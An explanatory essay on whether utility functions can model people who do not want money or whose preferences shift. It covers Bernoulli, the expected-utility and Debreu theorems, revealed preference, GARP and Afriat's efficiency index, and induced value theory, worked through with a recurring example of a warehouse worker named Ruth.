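# Utility models of human choice when people do not want money or their preferences are unstable

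## What a utility function is, and two objections to using one

A utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to describe how people shop, save and work. Game theorists use them to describe how people act when the result also depends on what others do. Some computer scientists try to infer them from records of behaviour so that a machine can act on someone's behalf. A person maximises utility if they choose the available option with the highest number.

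Two objections to utility models come up often. The first is that the models seem to assume people seek as much money as they can get, when many do not. The second is that people's preferences change from one choice to the next, so no single function describes them. The two objections are easy to confuse because the same behaviour can look like evidence for either.

Ruth works by the hour in a warehouse. One Thursday her supervisor offers her $180 for six hours of overtime that Saturday, and she turns it down. The next Thursday the supervisor offers her the same hours and pay, and she accepts. If her daughter had a football match on the first Saturday, the two offers were different, because only the first meant missing the match. Someone who didn't know about the match might conclude from the first week that Ruth doesn't care much about money, or from both weeks that her preferences are unstable,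 and both conclusions could be wrong.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, meaning that a person ranks one thing against another. "Ruth prefers the $180 shift to a free Saturday" states a preference, but "Ruth likes money" does not because it makes no comparison. If she ranks the shift and the free Saturday as equally good, she is indifferent between them.

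Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure and assumed that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Around the start of the twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Preference then became the basic concept, and utility became a way of writing it down in numbers. Analysts need these numbers, but people can choose without them. The economist David Levine, in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, warns against reading the numbers as units of happiness that someone might find in the brain.

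Suppose Ruth ranks a paid shift above a free Saturday, and a free Saturday above working unpaid. An economist could assign these options 3, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 would do as well, since only the order matters. The 3 and the 1 do not mean that Ruth likes the paid shift three times as much as working unpaid. Economists call such an assignment an ordinal utility function. One exists for Ruth's three options if she can compare any two of them and her comparisons do not run in a circle.

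A ranking of outcomes is not enough to settle a choice that involves chance. Suppose Ruth ranks a sunny free Saturday first, a paid shift second and a rainy free Saturday last, and she must accept or decline the shift on Thursday, before she knows the weather. An analyst can look for the chance of sun at which she would be equally content with either answer. Suppose it is 60%. If the sunny Saturday gets 10 and the rainy one 0, the shift must get 6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. She therefore declines the shift when the chance of sun is 70%, which makes the free Saturday worth 7, and accepts it when the chance is 50%, which makes the free Saturday worth 5.

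These numbers are cardinal, meaning that the differences between them matter. Squaring them to get 100, 36 and 0 keeps the order but gives wrong predictions. At a 40% chance of sun, the free day would score 40 against 36, so we would expect Ruth to stay at home, but she doesn't. Doubling the original numbers and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5, which leaves the tipping point at 60%. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes but rank temperature gaps in the same order. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered this way of measuring preference through gambles in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944, in the work that founded game theory.

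### Where money comes in

These definitions do not mention money. Money is one of the things a person's ranking may depend on, and even someone who cared about nothing else need not value it in proportion to its amount. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, Daniel Bernoulli (1954) imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so on average it pays 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised not to buy it at the same price, since the ticket's utility depends on who holds it.

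His rule was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. If wealth x grows by a small amount dx, utility grows by b × dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these increases from a starting wealth of a gives a utility of b log(x/a). Every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much as going from 200 to 400.

Bernoulli applied the rule to a fair bet. A player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 at even odds, and so ends with either 50 or 150. The average is still 100 ducats, but the average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of √(50 × 150) ≈ 86.6. The bet therefore leaves the player no better off than someone who owns 86.6 ducats for certain, a cost of more than 13 ducats. A player who starts with 200 and stakes the same 50 ends with 150 or 250, which is worth √(150 × 250) ≈ 193.6, so the cost is little more than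 6 ducats.

The theory grew out of a puzzle posed by Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 1 ducat if that takes one throw, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to Paul's average winnings, and the number of throws has no limit, so the average is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. Under the logarithmic rule, the game is worth about 4 ducats to a man who owns 100, and about 6 to a man who owns 1,000.

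Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached a similar solution in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes. Cramer's first version differs from Bernoulli's on whether a person can stop wanting more money, which bears on the money objection. Bernoulli's curve never stops rising, so a very rich man still wants another ducat, only less keenly. Cramer supposed, for simplicity, that any sum above 2²⁴ ducats (nearly 17 million) would please him no more than 2²⁴ itself, so his curve goes flat. He then admitted that this was not quite right, because 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much, and he tried a square root instead. Economists use the term nonsatiation for the assumption that some slightly different option is always better, so nobody ever has enough of everything.

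Bernoulli did not think his rule held for everybody. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would, because the value of money to someone depends on what they could do with it.

Confusing utility with money is especially common in game theory, because game theorists call the numbers in their tables "payoffs". A payoff is the number that a player's utility function assigns to an outcome. In Levine's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. If neither confesses, each gets 10. If both confess, each gets 2. If only one confesses, that one gets 20 and the other gets −9. Each player gets a higher payoff by confessing, whatever the other does (20 rather than 10, or 2 rather than −9), so both confess and each gets 2.

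Now suppose those figures are thousands of dollars, and each prisoner cares about the partner's dollars exactly as much as their own. Each prisoner's utility is then the sum of the two amounts, which is 20 if both stay silent, 11 if only one confesses, and 4 if both confess. Staying silent is now better whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma, even though the amounts of money haven't changed.

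The Prisoner's Dilemma does not require selfish players either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory describes two saints who care little for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other those of Bogotá, and an aid agency's rules for dividing its donation put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's utility function is supposed to cover everything the player cares about.

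Some theorists go further and, following a proposal the economist Paul Samuelson made in 1938, define utility as whatever a person's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. People then maximise utility by definition, so neither generosity nor idleness could refute the claim that they do. The entry openly accepts this circularity. It also allows that someone who holds this view might conclude from people's behaviour that the theory is of little help in describing them.

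### Ways of not wanting money

Suppose that Ruth turned down the $180 every week. She might have enough money, with her rent paid and nothing more she would buy, so that her curve has gone flat like Cramer's. Or she might want the money but want her Saturday more. An observer could tell which is true by offering her the $180 as a gift. If she has enough money, she will hardly bother to collect it, but if she values the time more, she will take the gift, and she may well take the shift too if it pays $400.

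Ruth might also care about what other people get. She might prefer that the next person on the list, a colleague with debts, got the shift, or she might resent a rate that the agency staff beside her don't receive. Money matters to her in both cases, but her utility function has to include other people's pay as well as her own.

Refusing payment for certain things is a separate case. Ruth might gladly cover a sick friend's shift as a favour but feel insulted if the friend insisted on paying her. Adding money makes the offer worse for her. A model that describes her options only by hours and dollars will mispredict her choices, because she sees a favour and a paid shift as different acts even when the hours are the same.

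Finally, there may be things she will not trade at any price. If Saturday is her sabbath, she gives the same answer to $180 and $18,000. She may rank the sabbath above any sum of money, or she may be unable to rank them because she has no common measure for comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and notes that environmental economists disagree about how far environmental damage is comparable to a loss of money. An ordinary utility function assigns a number to every option, which ranks any two of them, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who is unable to rank them.

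### Ways of being unstable

If Ruth says no one week and yes the next, her answers may be varying at random. If she values the shift and the free Saturday almost equally, almost anything could change her choice, and people also make mistakes. Game theorists have long allowed for this. The economist Reinhard Selten used the term "trembling hand" for the possibility that a player intends one move and makes another. On this view, choices need only fit a utility function statistically, more often than not.

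The supervisor's wording could also matter. "Can you give up your Saturday?" and "Do you want an extra $180?" describe the same offer, but Ruth might answer them differently. The wording may push her the same way every time, unlike random variation. Some researchers hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, partly from the wording and the setting. If so, people may have no settled ranking for the wording to distort.

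Ruth may instead have been worn out on the first Thursday and rested on the second. Eating varies with blood sugar, and many other behaviours vary with hormones and age. Such variation can be orderly. If Ruth always refuses when tired and always accepts when rested, one utility function that includes her tiredness describes her choices in both weeks.

Perhaps Ruth had never worked a Saturday and discovered that she liked the quiet only when she tried one. Learning about one's own tastes is easy to confuse with learning about the world. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities will stop buying it if they stop believing that it does, even though they feel the same about cavities. Likewise, a worse weather forecast would change Ruth's answer from no to yes even if her utilities stayed at 10, 6 and 0. People also have to learn how a situation works. Subjects who play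 the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory tend to cooperate at first and defect after some rounds, and the encyclopedia advises experimenters to infer utilities only once behaviour has settled.

The remaining possibility is that Ruth's preferences have changed lastingly. Such changes are usually explained by habit, imitation, parental influence or religious conviction. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like lasting change in preferences is not. They explained addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising as the responses of people with stable preferences to new prices, incomes and information. On their approach, one should ask whether Ruth's rent went up before deciding that her tastes had changed.

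The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this can work in every case. Models in which only beliefs change are subject to fairly strong constraints, so they may not be able to represent every change in people's preferences. Self-restraint and refining one's taste are also hard to make sense of unless wants themselves can change. The disagreement is difficult to settle by observation, because an analyst can usually suggest new information that Ruth might have picked up in between.

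### What the model is for

How much this matters depends on what the utility function is for. Ruth's supervisor wants to predict who will say yes next Thursday, and for that, Ruth's reasons hardly matter as long as the pattern holds. Many economists are content to work this way, and some insist on it because they want one theory that covers people, bees, firms and countries.

A union official who asks whether the overtime scheme makes Ruth better off is using the model to judge welfare, which is a more demanding use. Ruth may have taken the shift because a colleague was ill. As the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977, people act on concern for others, views about justice, and commitments to traditions and moral ideas, as well as on their own good. The encyclopedia concludes that preference cannot be closely tied to both welfare and choice. A common repair is to count only the preferences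 a person would have after calm deliberation with all the relevant facts, but there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be.

The third use is to infer what Ruth wants from what she has done. A friend or computer program answering shift offers for her while she is away would need to do this. Either would have only her past answers to go on, and those depend on her beliefs as well as her wishes. If she refused a Saturday shift, she may love free Saturdays even when she expects rain, or she may like them only mildly and have expected sun. The refusal fits both explanations equally well, so the friend can't tell from it what answer she would want if the forecast changed.

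## Theory: what choices must be like before a utility function can be read off them

To infer a utility function from Ruth's choices, an observer must assume that she has a ranking that a function could represent. Two theorems from the 1940s and 1950s give conditions under which such a function exists. Both take the person's preferences as given and do not show how to find out what they are.

### Rankings of things

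In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a person's ranking of bundles of goods has a utility function if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as four bags of rice and one of beans. A ranking is complete if, for any two bundles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A person who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not have a utility function, because the number it assigned to A would have to be higher than itself.

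Continuity means that if A is better than B, then any bundle close enough to A is also better than B. Suppose Ruth cares about rest first and looks at money only to break ties. She prefers eight hours' rest and $100 to eight hours' rest and $50, but if the first offer included even slightly less rest, she would prefer the other. No utility function fits this ranking. A utility function would have to give each amount of rest its own range of numbers, to cover the different sums of money that might go with it, and the ranges couldn't overlap. Each range would therefore contain a fraction that no other range contained. But there are too few fractions for every length of time between seven and eight hours to have its own, because all the fractions can be put in a numbered list and all those lengths can't.

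A person who refuses to sell one particular thing at any price need not have this problem. Suppose no sum would persuade Ruth to work on her sabbath. An analyst can assign 1 to keeping it and 0 to breaking it, then add m/(1 + m) for m dollars. Because m/(1 + m) is always less than 1, every offer that keeps the sabbath scores higher than every offer that breaks it. If two offers both keep it or both break it, the one with more money scores higher, which matches Ruth's preference for more money.

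### Rankings of gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page in an online economics handbook, describes it as a move from Bernoulli's utility of wealth to a utility defined over gambles. The theorem has four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are the same as before but now apply to lotteries. The third, continuity, means that if Ruth ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one for certain. Her 60% chance of a sunny Saturday was a gamble of this kind.

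Under the fourth axiom, independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Lukas Beck, 2024) gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to tea. If a coin toss decides whether they get a drink, they should also prefer "coffee if heads, nothing if tails" to "tea if heads, nothing if tails".

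If Ruth satisfies all four axioms, there is a function whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery as she does. The analyst can find it as before, by scoring the sunny Saturday 1 and the rainy one 0. The paid shift then scores 0.6, because Ruth thinks it is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of sun. Suppose a lottery gives her an even chance of the shift or the sunny Saturday. Independence lets the analyst replace the shift with that gamble, so the lottery amounts to an 80% chance of sun (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), which is also the average of the two scores.

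The sabbath example is a bigger problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory than for Debreu's. Suppose Ruth's best outcome is a free sabbath with $18,000, her middle one is a free sabbath with nothing, and her worst is working on the sabbath. Continuity implies that she would accept a small enough risk of the worst outcome if she otherwise got the best one. If she would accept no risk at all, she has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

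Critics reject the independence axiom more often than any other. In experiments based on an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain prize over a larger but riskier one, then choose the riskier one when the experimenter cuts the chance of winning each by the same proportion. Someone who did this every time would have stable preferences, but their choices would not maximise the average of any utility function.

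Neither theorem requires the options to be sums of money. They could be bags of rice, free Saturdays or other people's dinners. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood considers defining "preferring" A to B as expecting more money from A. Such preferences would satisfy the axioms automatically, but he calls the definition silly. It would imply that a rational person should pay any price for a ticket in Peter's coin-tossing game, and should never pay more for insurance than it pays out on average, so the insurance business could not exist. It would also make utility redundant, since the expected sum of money could replace it.

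The theorems assume that a person has ranked a great many options. Those Wedgwood discusses require preferences over infinitely many, and nobody has compared that many things. Some theorists treat utility as only a redescription of a ranking, so for them someone with gaps in their ranking has no single utility function. Others think utility measures how strongly a person wants things, which is a psychological fact. On that view, a person with gaps might still have a utility function, although the theorems couldn't prove it.

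### What purchases reveal

An observer can see Ruth's choices but not her ranking. In 1938 Samuelson tried to do without the ranking and derive the theory of demand from restrictions on purchases alone, because economists at the time thought utility was impossible to measure. If Ruth buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, the first is revealed preferred to the second. His rule, now called the weak axiom, was that she will not then buy the second when she could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of purchases and showed that the extended rule has the same implications for demand as a utility function. Samuelson's programme was meant to remove utility from economics but, as Beck remarks, it produced tools for deriving it.

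In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The test he used is now known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A list passes if, whenever a chain of purchases reveals bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B, the shopper never buys B on an occasion when A would have cost less. Suppose Ruth makes two trips to the shop:

| Trip | Price of rice | Price of beans | Ruth buys | She pays | Her other bundle would cost |
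|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 1 beans | $9 | $6 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 1 rice, 4 beans | $9 | $6 |

On each trip, Ruth could have bought the other bundle and had $3 left, so she seems to prefer the first bundle on the first trip and the second bundle on the second. If the spare $3 would have bought her something she wanted, as nonsatiation assumes, she can't be indifferent between the bundles. A utility function would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other, so no utility function can represent her choices.

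Now suppose Ruth had bought the same bundles in the opposite order, mostly beans on the first trip and mostly rice on the second. On each trip she would have bought more of the cheaper food and paid $6, and the other bundle would have cost $9. Neither purchase reveals a preference between the bundles, because the other bundle cost more than she spent, so the two purchases pass GARP.

Afriat's theorem says that a list of purchases passes GARP if and only if some utility function with nonsatiation fits all of them. Finding one means solving a set of inequalities. Each trip t gets a utility u<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub>, roughly the value of an extra dollar on that trip. For every pair of trips t and s, the numbers must satisfy

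u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of bundle s at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t).

For the swapped purchases, setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, because 0 ≤ 0 + (9 − 6). The analyst can then score a bundle of r bags of rice and b bags of beans by the smaller of 2r + b − 6 and r + 2b − 6. On each trip, no bundle costing $6 or less scores more than 0, and the one Ruth bought scores exactly 0, so she could not have done better. For her original purchases, the inequalities become u<sub>2</sub> ≤ u<sub>1</sub> − 3λ<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> ≤ u<sub>2</sub> − 3λ<sub>2</sub>. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

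### How badly a shopper fails

One inconsistent choice is enough to fail GARP, so economists often measure how close a shopper came to passing with an efficiency index that Afriat proposed in 1973. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) define the index using a number e between 0 and 1. A chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear.

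Ruth spent $9 on each trip, when the bundle she bought on the other trip would have cost $6. At e = 0.9 her budget shrinks to $8.10, so she could still have afforded the other bundle with money to spare, and the contradiction remains. It disappears when 9e = 6, because she then has nothing to spare and could be indifferent between the two. Her index is therefore 6/9, or 2/3.

Polisson and Quah interpret the index in terms of the cost of reaching a given level of utility. An analyst can assign Ruth any well-behaved utility function, and on at least one trip she could still have reached the same utility for about a third less money. Under the best-fitting function, she could not have saved much more than that on any trip.

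The gap between the index and 1 equals the share of her money Ruth could have saved only because her example is symmetrical. If she had bought each bundle on the trip when it was cheaper, she would have spent $12 instead of $18, which is a third less. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives a case where the two shares differ. Two purchases each cost 1, and at the prices of the other trip, one bundle would have cost 0.5 and the other 0.8. The index is 0.8, because removing either comparison breaks the cycle and the one at 0.8 is removed first. Buying each bundle at the other trip's prices would have saved 35%, not the 20% gap between the index and 1.

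*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also miss a failure. Suppose Ruth's second purchase had been two bags of rice and five of beans, for $12. That bundle would have cost $9 on the first trip, exactly what she spent then, and her first bundle would have cost only $6 on the second trip. She fails GARP, but shrinking the first budget by any amount, however small, removes the contradiction, so her index is 1.

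A shopper can also pass GARP without being thrifty. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys one unit of each good when both cost 1, and two of each when both cost 2. This shopper passes, although buying more on the cheap day and less on the expensive one would have saved money. They think the shopper should pass, since the second purchase might have been for a festival.

### One ranking for both trips

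A shopper can want more food at a festival and still satisfy GARP, but GARP assumes that her ranking of bundles stays the same. Suppose Ruth ate so much rice after the first trip that she went off it. On the first trip her utility might have been r<sup>8/9</sup> × b<sup>1/9</sup>. With this function, she always spends eight ninths of her budget on rice, so she spends $8 on four bags of rice and $1 on a bag of beans. If the exponents have swapped by the second trip, she spends $1 on one bag of rice and $8 on four bags of beans. Each purchase was the best she could have made given her tastes that day, so the two no longer contradict each other.

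So when Ruth fails GARP, the test doesn't show whether she failed to choose the best bundle she could afford or her ranking changed between trips. Echenique imagines a shopper whose purchases alternate between her Dr Jekyll and her Mr Hyde, each with sensible tastes, and notes that sufficiently unstable preferences can explain any data. Nobody could fail a test that allowed unlimited changes in taste, but some later tests allow limited ones.

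The efficiency index does not measure how often tastes change either. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each shop ten times and switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set for nine trips and Bob alternates, yet both have an index of 0.8.

None of this bears on the money objection. Someone who gives away half their income can pass GARP, and a miser can fail it.

### What the observer has to know

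The two-trip example assumes that the observer knows what Ruth could have bought. If the shop had only one bag of beans left on the first trip, she could not have bought four, so her choices would not contradict each other, even though the price list and the receipt would look the same.

Knowing the menu may not be enough, because people sometimes care about the menu itself. Sen gave two examples in 1993. In one, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple, and then an apple to nothing. In the other, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what they think of the host. Both people are inconsistent under Samuelson's rule, even if neither has changed their mind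 about apples or tea.

An obvious repair is to describe the options more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, gives the example of someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. They may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for Schwarz, or like taking whatever is on the left. They might even prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. If the analyst includes every detail that might matter, no option ever comes up twice, and there are no choices left to compare. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with, but Schwarz says that real people care about other things as well, and he knows of no good solution.

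The observer also needs to know what the person believed, as with Ruth's refusal of the Saturday shift. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues from this that choices alone cannot reveal preferences. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what Sam does next. The observer cannot easily work out a person's beliefs from behaviour either, because that requires already knowing the person's preferences.

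Schwarz thinks Hausman's argument needs refining. The theory of consumer choice assumes that people know what they are getting. Theories that allow for uncertainty can treat picking up a doubtful apple as a gamble that yields an apple if it is real and a lump of wax if it isn't. But to set up this gamble, the analyst has to know how the person sees the act, perhaps as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", and can't learn that from the choice alone.

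### Defining preference as choice

Many economists reply that they use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in choices. In this sense, "Ruth prefers rice to beans" means that she would choose rice in certain circumstances when beans were available, and implies nothing about what goes on in her mind. Beck calls the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer the most infamous supporters of this position. In 2008 they argued that economic models are not about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute those models.

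Hausman's argument is one objection to this. Another is that preferences could no longer explain choices. "Ruth chose rice because she preferred it" would mean only that she chose it because she chose it.

Thoma defends the definition partly because it lets a theory apply to people however they reach their decisions. Beck replies that a preference could be whatever inner state turns options into choices, regardless of what that state consists of. Economists could then talk about minds and still ignore the details.

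Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be states of mind. She describes a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to keep calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices, a ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and people rarely form such detailed attitudes. Beck answers that the ranking can describe the whole mechanism behind the woman's choices, most of which she need not be aware of. An observer who saw her only on quiet days would infer that she always prefers coffee to tea. This would fit every observed choice, but it would misdescribe the mechanism and wrongly predict that she drinks coffee on the day of the meeting. So the definition may be good enough for predicting choices in familiar circumstances, where beliefs and motives stay much the same, but predicting choices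 in new circumstances requires some idea of what produces them.

To deal with mistaken beliefs, Thoma proposes that analysts describe options in line with what the person believes, and include any perceived feature that would change the choice. Schwarz doubts that matching the person's beliefs is enough. Someone may know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mix up the cups and take the petrol. Describing the options as a cup of water and a cup of petrol seems to match their beliefs, but it would wrongly imply that they prefer petrol. Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choice because they care about it, so finding such features still means studying people's motives.

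The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the definition against the complaint about explanation. She relies on an account of causation in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Beck tests this on the coffee drinker and the coin toss. If someone grabbed the coffee drinker's hand and made her pick up the tea, that would change her first choice, but she would still rather toss a coin for coffee than for tea. To change both choices, an intervention would have to act on whatever in her produces them both, and that isn't a choice. Another version of Vredenburgh's defence is that circumstances cause choices, so the meeting causes the coffee drinker to choose tea. Beck accepts that this works in some cases, but thinks the circumstances will often have to include people's expectations, which are the kind of mental state the definition was supposed to avoid.

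### Whether everyone maximises something

Some people make the much stronger claim that every agent maximises a utility function, however erratic its behaviour. In online arguments about whether humans have utility functions, defenders of this claim start with any computer program that correctly predicts what Ruth will do. They then describe a second program that, at each moment, assigns 1 to the action the first program predicts and 0 to every other action open to her, and picks the action with the highest number. This second program maximises utility, behaves exactly as Ruth does, and is hardly more complicated than the first.

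The recipe works for any behaviour that a program can predict, including Ruth's two shopping trips. On the first trip it gives a score of 1 to four bags of rice and one of beans, and on the second it gives 1 to one bag of rice and four of beans. These scores don't contradict each other because, as in Schwarz's example of Monday afternoon in Paris, each applies to a purchase on a particular occasion, and no occasion happens twice.

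Critics object that such a function predicts nothing, because the 1 can be assigned only after the program has computed what Ruth will do or, without the program, after she has done it. They compare the recipe to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Defenders reply that putting every agent in the same form makes it easier to compare them, for instance a person with a machine. But the form is the same for all agents, so any differences between them must come from their programs.

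A utility model is informative about a person only if it rules out some choices that the person could have made. To rule any out, the analyst has to describe options broadly enough that the same option can come up again, and hold the person's ranking of options fixed from one occasion to the next. Most models also restrict the form of the utility function, for instance by letting it depend only on what the person receives, or by requiring the utility of a gamble to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

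With even a few restrictions, the swapped purchases rule out some later ones, whereas the recipe with 1s and 0s would allow any purchase. Suppose that on a third trip rice and beans both cost $1 a bag and Ruth spends $5, which would buy either of her earlier bundles. If her ranking is fixed, she will buy at least one bag of each. She can't buy five bags of rice and no beans, for example, because that would have cost $5 at the second trip's prices, and she spent $6 on four bags of rice and one of beans instead. So she prefers the mixed bundle, which she could also afford on the third trip.

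If Ruth buys the five bags of rice anyway, her tastes may have changed, or she may be cooking for a guest who can't eat beans. The analyst could keep the fixed ranking by adding the guest to the description of the options. Beck discusses a proposal by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli that such additions are legitimate only if there is evidence that the person's preferences depend on the added feature. The analyst could check whether Ruth also leaves out the beans the next time the guest comes to dinner.

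## Theory: where the models assume that people want money

Economists assume that people want money when they test purchases for consistency, put a value on things, run experiments or explain why people avoid risk. Neither Debreu's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's requires this assumption. It takes several forms, and a person who violates one may satisfy the others.

### Never having enough

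GARP relies on nonsatiation, the assumption that some slightly different bundle is always better. The better bundle need not contain more of everything, so someone who always wants slightly less noise satisfies the assumption.

Suppose Ruth has $10 for lunch, soup costs $2 a bowl and rolls cost $1 each. She prefers two bowls and one roll to any other lunch, including larger ones. With s bowls and r rolls, an analyst could write her utility as −(s − 2)² − (r − 1)², which is 0 at her favourite lunch and negative everywhere else. That lunch costs $5, so she leaves $5 unspent. She would buy the same lunch if she had $20, or if soup fell to $1. A utility function can describe Ruth's preferences even though they violate nonsatiation, the assumption that there is always something she would like better.

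An observer who assumed nonsatiation could also misjudge her shopping. On each of her two trips for rice and beans, she passed up a bundle that cost $3 less, and it was the bundle she bought on the other trip. These choices violate GARP. But suppose she wanted only five bags of food of any kind and had no use for the spare $3. Then the two bundles are equally good to her, and she could pick either one on either trip. A utility function that gives 1 to any bundle of five or more bags and 0 to the rest fits both purchases.

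If an analyst allows flat stretches like this, the whole utility function can be flat. A function that gives 0 to every bundle also fits Ruth's purchases, because nothing she could have afforded scores higher than what she bought. It fits anybody's purchases at any prices, so no list of purchases could fail the test. This is why Afriat's theorem is restricted to utility functions with nonsatiation.

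The restriction is milder than it sounds, because people can use spare money for things other than food. Ruth could have put the $3 towards her rent or given it to her brother. The excuse works only for someone who has no use for the money, now or later, for themselves or anyone else.

Economists also use nonsatiation to prove that a competitive market leaves no way of making one person better off without making another worse off. Suppose Viktor owns a spare coat he will never wear, and has no use for more money. Coats sell for $80, and Omar, who is cold, has $60. Viktor has no reason to sell, so he keeps the coat, although giving it to Omar would make Omar better off and Viktor no worse off.

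### What a price measures

Economists often measure how much a person values something by their willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give up for it. Money serves as a common unit for comparing toothaches, coffee and clean air. These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that a dollar matters about equally to everyone.

Omar has $1,000 in all and Lena has $100,000. They have equally bad toothaches, which a dentist can cure. Suppose the utility of money is logarithmic for both of them, as Bernoulli proposed, and a cure adds as much utility as losing a tenth of their money would take away. Omar would then pay up to $100 for the cure and Lena up to $10,000. If a cup of coffee adds as much utility as losing a thousandth of their money would take away, Omar would pay up to $1 for it and Lena up to $100. Lena would therefore pay as much for a coffee as Omar would to cure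 his toothache.

Viktor has the same toothache and $50,000, but has never found a use for more than $20,000. His curve matches theirs up to that level and is flat above it. Losing $30,000 would leave him no worse off, so he would pay at least that much for anything he wanted even slightly.

| | Money | Would pay for the cure | Would pay for the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | $1,000 | $100 | $1 |
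| Lena | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Viktor | $50,000 | $32,000 | $30,020 |

An official who added up these amounts to decide whom to treat would count Lena's relief as a hundred times Omar's. The figures still make sense for Omar or Lena alone, since each would pay a hundred times as much for the cure as for the coffee. Viktor's figures correctly rank the cure above the coffee but make it look only about 7% more valuable.

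The figures correctly predict that Lena and Viktor will bid $5,000 for the dentist's last appointment and Omar won't. They fail as a measure of need, though the claim that the three toothaches are equally bad is an extra assumption that nobody could check from people's choices. An analyst can double all of Omar's utilities without changing any prediction about him, so comparing him with Lena requires other evidence, such as a dentist's examination.

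### Paying people to have preferences

To test a theory of markets, an economist needs to know what the buyers and sellers want, but ordinary shoppers' wants are hidden. Under induced value theory, which the American economist Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976), the experimenter avoids this problem by paying people in a laboratory to want particular things.

Suppose an experimenter promises Ruth $5 for the first token she buys, $3 for the second and $1 for the third. If tokens cost $2 each, she makes a profit of $3 from buying one, $4 from two and $3 from three. As long as she always prefers more money to less, she should buy two, whatever the shape of her utility curve. The experimenter can work out how many tokens she will want at any price without knowing anything else about her tastes.

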